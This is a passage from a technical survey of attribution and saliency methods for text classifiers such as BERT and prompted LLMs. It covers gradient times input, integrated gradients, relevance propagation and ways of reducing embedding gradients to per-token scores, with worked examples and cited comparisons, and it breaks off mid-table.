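# Saliency and attribution maps for text classifiers: tracing decisions to tokens, and how much a reader can use

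## What an attribution map of a text is

An attribution map is a list of numbers that shows how much each part of a text contributed to a classifier's decision. A text classifier is a model that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. The map gives one number to each token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads as a unit. Software usually displays the numbers by colouring the words. Researchers also call the list a saliency map, or a heatmap when it appears in colour. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) write in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that a developer can use such maps to debug a model, and a doctor can use them to see what an automated diagnosis was based on.

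### From a review to a label

Suppose a BERT classifier must label the review "Dull plot, superb acting." as positive or negative. BERT is a language model that Google trained on books and Wikipedia, and developers adapt it to a task by training it further on labelled examples (fine-tuning). A tokenizer first cuts the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries in BERT's case, according to *V2W-BERT* (2021). The review becomes "dull", "plot", a comma, "superb", "acting" and a full stop; a rarer word might split into several pieces. The tokenizer also adds a classification marker at the start and a separator at the end, which makes eight tokens.

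The model then turns each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. *Comparing BERT against traditional machine learning text classification* (2020) explains that BERT's input vector is the sum of three parts, which represent the token, its position, and the segment it belongs to. BERT uses segments because it can also take a pair of texts, such as a question and an answer. In the version that *A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs* (2025) describes, which has 110 million parameters, every vector has 768 components. The vectors pass through 12 layers of a transformer, a network in which each layer recomputes every token's vector from a weighted mixture of all of them. By the last layer, the vector at "plot" also depends on "dull", and the vector at the classification marker depends on the whole review.

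A final layer holds one row of trained weights per class. It multiplies the marker's vector by each row to get a score for that class, also called a logit. Say the scores are 2.1 for positive and 0.4 for negative (all the numbers for this review are invented). The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of about 0.85 and 0.15, so the classifier outputs the label "positive".

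To classify a review with a prompted large language model, the developer writes an instruction, adds the review and asks for a one-word answer. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as the possible next token and has no row of weights for the class "positive", so the class score is the score of the label's token. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) attributes the logit of the predicted class for BERT, and the logit of a token such as "0" or "1" that follows the prompt for the generative models LLaMA and Qwen.

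A label may not correspond to a single token. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify the diabetes risk of 768 patients as HIGH or LOW. Each word can appear as several different tokens, depending on capitals and a leading space, so they added up the probabilities of all its variants. When a label is split into several tokens, *ABLE* (2026) sums their log-probabilities.

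Both kinds of classifier are in use. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fine-tuned encoders, such as BERT, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks. The encoders matched or beat the two large models and were much cheaper and faster. Newer models have since replaced those two. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted models did better more often on average, but not on genre and topic labels that follow detailed guidelines. Speed is another reason to keep the small models. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, puts a specialised classifier at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision and a large language model at half a second to five seconds.

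### One signed score per token

An attribution method is a function that takes a model, a text of n tokens and a class, and returns n numbers, one per token. These numbers are the attribution map. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) give nearly the same definition in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, a mapping from n tokens to n scores. Most methods return signed scores, positive if the token raised the class score and negative if it lowered it.

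The definition includes the class because the same review has one map for "positive" and another for "negative". *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) explains only the class the model predicted, which is the usual practice. *ABLE* instead scores every token of a question against every answer option, producing a table for each question with one column per option. Liu and colleagues explain the log-odds of HIGH against LOW, so one map serves both labels.

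The map also depends on whether the method explains the class score or the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the unnormalised score for generating images typical of a class, because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. A map of the probability of "positive" can therefore credit a word that only lowered the score of "negative".

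For the sample review, a map for the class "positive" might look like this.

| Token | Score | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| dull | −1.1 | blue, 48% strength |
| plot | +0.1 | red, 4% |
| , | 0.0 | grey |
| superb | +2.3 | red, 100% |
| acting | +0.4 | red, 17% |
| . | +0.1 | red, 4% |

The program divides each score by the largest absolute score in the text, then uses the sign to choose the hue and the size to set the strength of the colour. Sundararajan and colleagues used the same palette, with red for positive, blue for negative and grey for zero. Because the scores are scaled within each text, the strongest token always gets full colour, even where no token moved the class score much, so a reader cannot compare two coloured texts by eye.

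A displayed map may also omit part of the input. Liu and colleagues hid the chat format's boilerplate from their maps to make them easier to read, although the model still processed it as input. For one patient, they compared a map of the plain prompt with a map of the same prompt with an added statement that a missed case and a false alarm were equally costly. The overall patterns were similar, but several tokens, including "diabetes" and the glucose reading "148", shifted from HIGH towards LOW.

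### Baseline and completeness

The score of +2.3 for "superb" is measured against a baseline, a neutral input to which the method compares the real one to find each token's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues base this comparison on how people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For the sample review, the baseline could be the same text with a mask token in place of every word and punctuation mark. Suppose the class score for "positive" on this all-mask text is 0.3. The real review scored 2.1, which leaves a difference of 1.8 to explain.

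The token scores in the table add up to exactly 1.8, which is the class score minus its value at the baseline. Scores that sum to this difference satisfy a property called completeness.

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here f is the class score, x the text and x′ the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check on how a method accounts for the score. They advise developers to choose a baseline whose score is near zero, so that the map divides up the output itself. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) includes a near-zero score in its definition of a baseline.

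Completeness fixes the total of the attributions but not how that total is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs change from a baseline of 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, credits the whole rise to the first input, because the smaller input determines the output. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, credits half to each input. Both attributions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is "somewhat subjective".

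Such joint effects are common in language. In "not bad", neither word alone makes the phrase mildly favourable, so any pair of scores for "not" and "bad" has to split an effect that belongs to the combination. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) defend saliency methods but grant that a bag of per-token weights is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

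Text has no agreed baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues set the embeddings to zero, Bastings and Filippova also mention repeated mask tokens, and Zafar and colleagues use the vocabulary's entry for unknown words. Instead of choosing a single stand-in, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's position but treats its value as unknown, so it could be any entry in the vocabulary. Each choice defines an absent token differently, so two maps of the same prediction can differ even when both are computed correctly.

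### Three questions a map may answer

People read attribution maps as answers to at least three questions. The method determines which question a map answers, but the coloured text looks the same in every case.

A word is sensitive if a small change to its embedding would change the class score a lot.

Bastings and Filippova argue that how much an input contributed to a score should be kept separate from how sensitive the score is to that input. Suppose a class score is 5u + v, with u = 0.1 and v = 2. The score is more sensitive to u, because a small change in u moves it five times as far as the same change in v. But v contributed more to the score, 2 compared with 0.5 for u, measured from zero.

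Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) found the same problem in a real model in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They computed sensitivity maps for the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". For a simple recurrent network, an older design that processes words one after another, the map gave most of the weight to the second clause and almost none to "I hate the movie". But the network correctly labelled the whole sentence very negative, and it confidently labelled the second clause positive when given that clause alone. The first clause must therefore have driven the negative label, despite its low weight in the map.

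In the review "Superb acting, wonderful music," either adjective alone may be enough for the label "positive". Deleting "superb" then changes little, because "wonderful" remains, and someone who tests words by deleting them one at a time could conclude that neither matters. To learn what is enough for the label, a reader needs a subset of the text that produces the same label by itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a measure called sufficiency, which keeps only the highest-ranking tokens and records how much the model's output changes.

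### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the classifier used, and plausibility is how reasonable the map looks to a person. A map can be plausible without being faithful. If a badly trained classifier labels a review "positive" whenever it contains a full stop, a faithful map puts all its weight on the full stop, while one that highlights "superb" is plausible but unfaithful.

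Odd-looking maps are sometimes useful. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a model to predict what type of answer a question calls for, and their map showed the name "charles" as a trigger for yes/no questions. No person would give that as a reason, but the map pointed to a correlation that the developers did not want in the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a map can improve readers' decisions without being faithful to the classifier. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Readers would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, although no map had anything to do with the classifier's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. They add that in court, the worst case may be a judge who relies on a plausible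 but unfaithful account of a prediction that someone will reoffend. In a later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they go further and treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. That seems too strong for a display meant to help people read, but they are right to separate plausibility from faithfulness, because an experiment with readers and a test against the model measure different things.

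### From pixels to tokens to readers

Saliency maps came to text from image classification. Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel and ranked the pixels by the size of that derivative, which needed only one backward pass through the network. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014) applied the idea to words and sentences, and later work includes the language-model methods that *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reviews.

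The idea fits text less well than images. A program can dim a pixel by half and still have an image, and a fully black picture is a valid input that people recognise as empty. A token cannot be dimmed, because the point halfway between the embedding of "superb" and a vector of zeros does not correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their all-zero baseline is not a valid text. Deleting the word avoids that difficulty but can leave a sentence unlike anything in the training data. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural input can even cause a large language model to refuse to respond.

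A person trying to understand a classifier's decision from its numbers therefore faces two problems. The first is getting from the numbers to the tokens. Gradients, the slopes of the class score, come one per embedding component, and the eight tokens of the sample review have 8 × 768 = 6,144 components. Other methods score parts of the network, such as attention heads, which do not correspond directly to words. Someone has to choose how to turn these values into eight scores, one per token.

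The other problem is that token maps can be hard for readers to understand. Zafar and colleagues complain that the maps highlight too many words, often scattered across the text, which makes more work for the reader. When Schuff and colleagues asked people how important a coloured word had been to a model, the answers depended partly on the word's length, although the colour already showed its importance.

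## Gradient methods

Gradient methods score each token i using the gradient of the class score f with respect to the token's embedding xᵢ. This gradient is a vector of partial derivatives, one for each component of the embedding (768 in BERT).

gᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ₁, ∂f/∂xᵢ₂, …, ∂f/∂xᵢ₇₆₈)

Each entry in a token's gradient is the rate at which the class score rises as one component of the token's embedding increases and everything else stays fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes the gradients for all tokens in one backward pass. Backpropagation needs the model's weights, so gradient methods do not work on models available only through an online service.

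### Plain gradient and gradient times input

A plain gradient map scores each token by the size (for instance, the vector length) of gᵢ, the gradient of the class score with respect to that token's embedding. If the embedding moves by a small vector δ, the class score changes by about gᵢ · δ, so the map measures how sensitive the score is to the token, not how much the token contributes to it.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its component and adds up the products.

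aᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ = Σ_c xᵢ_c × ∂f/∂xᵢ_c

The idea comes from linear models, where, as Sundararajan and colleagues note, practitioners routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature value to debug a prediction. In the earlier example of 5u + v, the products are the two contributions, 0.5 and 2. In a deep network, the product only estimates how far the class score would fall if the token's embedding were reduced to zeros, because the method assumes that the slope at the real input stays the same all the way down.

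### The saturation example

Because models are not linear, the estimate can fail completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the plain gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0, even though changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

When a review contains five glowing adjectives, a classifier's output may be on a plateau, where the gradient for each adjective is small. Taking the gradient of the class score (the input to the softmax) instead of the probability removes part of the problem, though plateaus inside the network remain. The slope of a softmax probability p with respect to its own class score is p(1 − p), which is 0.13 at a probability of 0.85 and only 0.001 at 0.999, so this slope shrinks as the probability approaches 1.

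### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x. It then multiplies each component's average slope by that component's change from x′ to x.

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here i is one embedding component, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, the amount x added to the output. The scores are now meant to measure how much each component contributed to the change in the class score between the baseline and the text.

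Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let h(α) be the class score at the point α along the line from x′ to x. By the chain rule, the slope of h is the sum over all components of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives the total of all the attribution scores. Since the sum is the slope of h, the integral also equals h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Adding up the component scores within each token doesn't change the total.

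The proof works for any smooth path between the two points, so completeness alone cannot justify the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues justify it by symmetry. If two inputs play the same role in a function and have equal values, they should get equal scores, and the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every function. Economists had already used the same formula, called Aumann–Shapley, to share costs.

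A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so it takes m evenly spaced points and averages their slopes.

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

With m = 5, the saturation example has points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. Two of the five slopes are 1, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. With m = 25, it is 0.96. Developers can therefore use completeness to check the estimate. If the scores do not add up to f(x) − f(x′), they should use more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to bring the sum within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

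Using more points in integrated gradients makes the scores' total more accurate but may hardly change the map's measured quality. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, tested a model that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The model was built on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. The error in the total levelled off at about 300 points. When they removed the highest-scoring words, the model's output changed in almost the same way whether the scores came from 50 points or 1,000.

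### How the baseline changes the result

The baseline enters the formula twice, as the start of the line and in the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. For 5u + v at u = 0.1 and v = 2, a baseline of zeros gives u a score of 0.5 and v a score of 2. A baseline of u = 0.5 and v = 1 gives them scores of −2 and 1. The function and the input are the same, but the score for u changes from positive to negative because 0.1 is greater than 0 and less than 0.5.

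Because of the same factor, any token whose embedding equals the baseline's gets a score of exactly zero, however much it affected the class score. With the unknown-token baseline that Zafar and colleagues use, a word that the tokenizer replaced with the unknown token always scores zero. Aghababaei and colleagues used this effect deliberately, keeping the start and end markers unchanged in the baseline so that they would get no weight.

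Aghababaei and colleagues then compared four fillings for the remaining positions: zeros, the mask token, the padding token (which fills up short texts), and the mean of the vocabulary's embeddings. The differences were small, but the mask token was consistently the worst in tests that removed or kept the top-scoring words. The other three were about equal. Zeros also gave an output near the neutral value at most text lengths, so the researchers chose them.

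That result is a little surprising, since RoBERTa's training included mask tokens throughout but never a vector of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that zeros might work because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero would represent the least important word possible. The argument is plausible for embeddings, but it does not guarantee that the rest of the network treats a row of zeros as an empty text.

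### Points that correspond to no text

Integrated gradients uses slopes at points between a zero vector and the vector for "superb", and these points don't correspond to any word. Aghababaei and colleagues quote an objection from the work behind discretized integrated gradients, a variant of the method, that such points "are not representative of text data". Training didn't constrain the model's behaviour there, so the slopes could be arbitrary.

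The best reply to the objection that points along the line are not words is that the method uses them only to divide up the difference between the network's values at the two ends. The network is a function of vectors, so it has a value at every point on the line, and strange behaviour in the middle cannot change the total. The objection also applies to the plain gradient, because a tiny step away from "superb" does not land on a word either.

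But the division among the tokens does depend on the slopes along the line, so the reply needs evidence on that point. If unnatural points were spoiling the maps, paths that stay closer to real text should give better ones. Discretized integrated gradients takes such a path, through points near real words, and Aghababaei and colleagues report that it brought no consistent improvement on RoBERTa. They also tested a sequential variant, which moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. It took about ten times as long (4.66 seconds per short text instead of 0.45) and improved only one of their two measures, on texts of up to ten tokens. The unnatural points therefore seem to do little harm for RoBERTa, but that may not hold for much larger models. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, found that integrated gradients failed to remove the noise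 from gradients in large transformers.

### Relevance propagation

Achtibat and colleagues build on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which needs no path. LRP starts with the class score at the output and works back through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it divides each neuron's share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that fed into it. This traces the score back to the input through the computation that this particular network performed.

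In an ordinary layer, neuron j sums its weighted inputs and a constant, zⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. The basic rule divides the neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, Wⱼᵢxᵢ.

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × Wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. A function with one input and one output, such as the max(0, z) inside many networks, passes its relevance to its input unchanged. Ideally, every layer's relevance adds up to the same total, a property called conservation. The token scores then sum to the class score instead of its difference from a baseline.

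In practice, the ε-rule assigns part of the output, and can assign all of it, to the constants bⱼ rather than to any token. The saturation example can be written as a network with a hidden neuron max(0, 1 − x) and an output of 1 minus that neuron. At x = 2 the hidden neuron is 0, so the whole output comes from the constant 1 and x gets no attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that use a baseline to avoid the problem of flat regions, but the ε-rule alone does not avoid it.

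### What attention and layer normalisation do to relevance

Transformers contain two operations that the basic rule was not designed for. An attention head computes each position's new vector as a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each token. It computes the weights by comparing the position's query vector with every token's key vector and applying a softmax to the resulting scores. A token therefore affects the result through both its value vector and the weights.

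Multiplying gradients by inputs double-counts products of two variables, such as an attention weight times a value. If a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the output is 2. The gradient is 4 with respect to the weight and 0.5 with respect to the value, so multiplying each gradient by its input gives 2, and the two results sum to 4, twice the output.

| Treatment of 0.5 × 4 = 2 | Relevance of the weight | Relevance of the value | Total |
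|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Weight held constant | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In a real attention head, the softmax can make the total relevance of the inputs differ from that of the output. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) treat gradient times input as a form of relevance propagation and prove that this difference depends on how the matching scores vary together with the token vectors. Some heads therefore get too much relevance and others too little.

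Layer normalisation does more damage. It subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do 2 and 6. Because scaling all the inputs by the same factor doesn't change the output, the products of slope and input must sum to zero. In practice, the layer also adds a small constant, now called ε, to the variance, and Ali and colleagues show that the share of relevance that survives is ε/(ε + variance). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 survives.

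One remedy is to treat the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants while computing the map. This is done by detaching them from the gradient calculation and then running gradient times input, which requires no extra computation. With this change, the summed token scores closely followed the class score, apart from the part absorbed by the layers' bias terms.

Ali and colleagues also tested the maps on film reviews. They started with a text of unknown tokens, restored the real words in order of relevance, and averaged the probability of the correct class as they did so. On SST-2, a set of single sentences, the average rose from 0.847 with plain gradient times input to 0.908 with the changes to attention and layer normalisation. Nearly all the gain came from the layer normalisation change, which reached 0.907 alone, while the attention change alone reached 0.855.

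### AttnLRP

Holding the attention weights constant gives the query and key vectors no relevance, so the map omits whatever made the model attend to one word and not another. Achtibat and colleagues' method, AttnLRP, sends relevance through the weights as well. Where two quantities are multiplied, each gets half of the product's relevance, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. Achtibat and colleagues approximate the softmax by its slope at the actual input, which gives the following rule.

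Rᵢ = zᵢ × (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

Here zᵢ is a matching score, sᵢ is the attention weight that the softmax computes from it, and Rᵢ′ is the relevance that arrives at that weight. If two tokens have matching scores of 2 and 0, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight, the first matching score gets 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second gets 0, so the other 0.76 is lost.

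Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss. A softmax over N tokens returns 1/N for each even when all its inputs are zero, so they argue that the missing relevance belongs to a hidden constant in the softmax. They keep strict conservation for matrix products and normalisation, where zero inputs give zero outputs. In image transformers, however, *HiLRP* (2026) found that AttnLRP retained only 29% of the relevance, while the rule with constant weights retained 82%. AttnLRP located objects better, but a map that keeps 29% of the relevance is hard to read as a breakdown of the class score.

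*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) finds another problem with the equal split, because the scores it gives depend on the order of multiplication. To compute 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, a network that multiplies 2 and 3 first gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while one that multiplies 3 and 4 first gives them 12, 6 and 6, even though both compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues had already made this complaint about LRP in general. Integrated gradients avoids the problem because slopes depend only on the function. A defender could answer that LRP is supposed to describe one network's actual computation, but the order of multiplication should be irrelevant to someone who wants to know why a review was classified as positive. In a standard transformer, the softmax sits between the two products, so they can't be regrouped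 as freely as in this example.

You and colleagues then compared maps of BERT with the effect of hiding one token at a time. On SST, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the rule that holds attention weights constant. On the longer IMDB reviews, the two rules were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated gradients had a correlation close to zero on both datasets. Low agreement does not prove a map wrong, because hiding one token can have little effect when other words support the same prediction. When You and colleagues removed many words in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better than the constant-weight rule on SST and worse on IMDB. For a fine-tuned BERT classifier, the constant-weight rule looks like the better default because it is simpler and conserves more relevance. AttnLRP is more useful for understanding why the model attended to particular tokens.

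Neither rule deals with word order. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing rules for transformers ignore the positional part of the input, which also breaks conservation.

### Grad-ELLM

Some methods combine gradients with attention weights. *Grad-ELLM* (Huang and Chan, 2026) does this for decoder-only language models, such as Llama, which predict each token from the ones before it. When such a model is prompted to classify text, the method explains the score of the label's token, for example "Positive".

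At the position where the model is about to write the label, an attention layer outputs the vector o = Σᵢ λᵢvᵢ, where λᵢ is the attention weight on token i and vᵢ is its value vector. Grad-ELLM computes the slope, w_c, of the label's score with respect to each component c of o, which Huang and Chan call a channel. It uses w_c as the importance of channel c and λᵢ as the importance of token i, and combines the two to score each token.

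Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ × Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c)

Suppose a layer has two channels with slopes of 1 and −0.5. If "superb" has an attention weight of 0.6 and a value vector of (2, 1), it scores 0.6 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.9. If "dull" has a weight of 0.3 and a value vector of (−1, 2), the product is 0.3 × (−1 − 1) = −0.6, which the method replaces with 0. The map therefore leaves out evidence against the label, and its scores do not satisfy completeness.

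Huang and Chan also rescale the matching scores to run from 0 to 1 instead of applying a softmax. A softmax turns scores of 5, 4 and 0 into attention weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, while rescaling gives 1, 0.8 and 0. The second token then counts almost as much as the first, and the map becomes denser. Finally, they add up the maps from several layers.

The derivation greatly simplifies the model by writing the label's score as a sum of contributions from the attention layers. This leaves out the feed-forward layers between them, where, as Achtibat and colleagues note, researchers have found that language models store factual knowledge. In the upper layers, the value vector at "plot" also carries information from earlier words, so the score for that position partly reflects those words too.

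Grad-ELLM's clearest advantage is speed. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, it took 0.32 seconds per text, compared with 0.63 for gradient times input and 6.45 for integrated gradients. Huang and Chan report that it had the best average on one of their two faithfulness measures, with no clear winner on the other. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they chose its number of layers separately for each model and dataset, using the same measures on which they compared the methods. They also ran integrated gradients with only 16 points, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Integrated gradients might have done better with 300 points, but at the same speed per point, each review would have taken about two minutes.

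## From embedding components to one score per token

Reducing a token's 768 gradient values to one score usually takes one line of code, but two common methods can rank the same tokens in opposite orders.

### Why single components are unreadable

The components of an embedding are coordinates along largely arbitrary axes, not properties such as "positive" or "plural". Suppose an engineer rotated every embedding in the model's table in the same way and added a first layer that rotated them back. The classifier would give every text the same class score as before, but the numbers in the embeddings and in their gradients would change. In two dimensions, for example, a 45-degree rotation turns the gradient (3, −3) into (4.24, 0), so the second component would seem to have lost all its importance.

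### Norms, means and dot products

Four formulas are commonly used to reduce the gradient gᵢ of token i, or gᵢ together with the embedding xᵢ, to one number.

L1 norm = Σ_c |gᵢ_c|

L2 norm = √(Σ_c gᵢ_c²)

Mean = (1/768) × Σ_c gᵢ_c

Dot product = Σ_c gᵢ_c × xᵢ_c

The L2 norm is the length of the gradient and measures how fast the class score rises when the embedding moves in the direction that raises it fastest. The L1 norm measures how fast the score rises when every component may move by the same small amount, up or down. The mean corresponds to increasing all the components together, and there is no particular reason to care about that direction. The dot product is gradient times input. Some researchers average the 768 products instead of adding them, which divides every score by 768 and does not change the ranking.

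Suppose token A has the gradient (3, −3), token B has the gradient (1, 1), and both have the embedding (1, 1). They could be the same word at two places in a text.

| Reduction | Token A | Token B | Keeps the sign | Keeps completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | 6 | 2 | no | no |
| L2 norm | 4.24 | 1.41 | no | no |
| Mean of the gradient | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| Dot product | 0 | 2 | yes | yes, if the components had it |

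Both norms rank A first, while the mean and the dot product rank B first. Shrinking A's embedding by a tenth lowers the class score by 0.3 through the first component and raises it by 0.3 through the second, so the score stays the same. Shrinking B's embedding by a tenth lowers the score by 0.2, so B contributes more to the score. But the classifier is more sensitive at A, because replacing A with a word whose embedding is (2, 1) would raise the score by about 3, while replacing B with that word would raise it by only about 1.

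Real maps disagree in the same way. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which the token "eastwood" scores highest under the L2 norm and lowest under the dot product. A developer who suspected that the classifier was reacting to actors' names could not tell from these maps whether it was.

Summing a token's component scores preserves completeness if the component scores already have it, as they do in integrated gradients, but taking a norm breaks it. If a token's two components score 0.5 and −0.3, their sum is 0.2 but their L2 norm is 0.58. *Jacobian Scopes* takes the L2 norm of integrated gradients, so its scores show the strength of each token's influence but no longer divide the output among the tokens.

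In most networks, gradient times input lacks completeness, meaning that its token scores do not sum to the class score. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, measured the gap between the summed token scores and the class score in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. On 200 factual prompts, the normalised gap was 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the plain gradient. A map of zeros would presumably have a gap of 1, so the gradient times input dot products accounted for essentially none of the class score. This fits Ali and colleagues' finding that normalisation layers destroy most of the relevance.

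### Tests on BERT, 2020 to 2022

Bastings and colleagues ran the clearest test of the reductions by planting tokens they knew the classifier would use. They enlarged the training set by a fifth with texts containing invented tokens, and let those tokens alone determine the new texts' labels. In the simplest version, the label depended on one token. In the others, it depended on two tokens appearing together or on their order. A model trained on this data labeled almost every text with planted tokens correctly, while a model trained on the original data did no better than chance, so the first model must have relied on the planted tokens. The researchers then counted how many of these tokens each method ranked at the top.

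The best reduction depends on the network. For BERT, the L1 and L2 norms found at least 99% of the planted tokens in seven of nine settings, and 87% in the worst. The mean of the gradient found 34% to 46%, and the dot product 29% to 59%. For an LSTM, an older network that reads words in sequence, the dot product found every single-token shortcut, while the norms found only about half of the tokens in the two-token shortcuts.

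BERT's normalisation may explain why the dot product did so badly. BERT normalises each token's full input vector, including the position and segment parts, before the first attention layer. Layer normalisation makes the products of gradient and input nearly cancel when summed, however much the token matters. If the software multiplies the gradient by this full vector, a ranking by dot product mostly reflects the small amounts left over. LSTM classifiers usually don't normalise their input vectors this way.

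Norms also did better than means in an earlier comparison. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) applied gradient times input to BERT and reduced the products to either their L2 norm or their mean. They scored the maps on five properties, including faithfulness and agreement with words people had highlighted, and averaged the results. On tweets, the L2 norm scored 0.754 and the mean 0.307. On film reviews, the mean scored 0.432, below the 0.517 for random scores.

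Dividing every token's total by 768 cannot change the ranking, so the problem with averaging must be that products with opposite signs cancel when added. The dot product has the same weakness. Atanasova and colleagues instead suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. The average they use to compare methods also mixes faithfulness with plausibility, so part of the norm's lead may only mean that its maps looked more reasonable to people.

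Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found an even larger gap. They gave multilingual models the same sentence pairs in English and in four other languages, and checked whether matching words received similar scores. The average correlation for gradient times input was 0.72 using the L2 norm and 0.06 using the mean. The plain gradient scored about 0.57 either way, because their software took absolute values first, which made the mean an L1 norm divided by the number of components.

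This second result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same test, a map that used only the size of the activations in one layer, without using the predicted label, reached 0.70. A word and its translation may have similar scores just because they are the same kind of word. The planted shortcuts are more convincing because the researchers knew which tokens decided the label.

### Tests on larger language models

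Newer tests differ in which method does best. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on prompts containing worked examples. All but one of the examples fitted two different rules, and the remaining one showed which rule was right. A good map should give that example a high score. The L1 norm of the gradient identified this example more often than the dot product did in most tasks, and integrated gradients did worst of the gradient methods in all of them.

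Ye and colleagues attribute the dot product's weakness to the length of the embeddings. With the same gradient of (1, 1), an embedding of (2, 2) scores 4 and one of (1, 1) scores 2. Length largely reflects facts about a word that don't depend on context, such as its frequency. Those facts were of no use in prompts made of letters, numbers and random words, but they might help in ordinary reviews. Adding up the token scores within each example also put signed scores at a disadvantage, because positive and negative dot products could cancel a second time, while norms could not cancel.

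Jantsch and colleagues got a different ranking on Llama-3.1-8B. They zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens and measured how the probability of the right answer changed, then repeated the test keeping only those tokens. Higher totals are better.

| Method | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | −3.27 | 0.06 |
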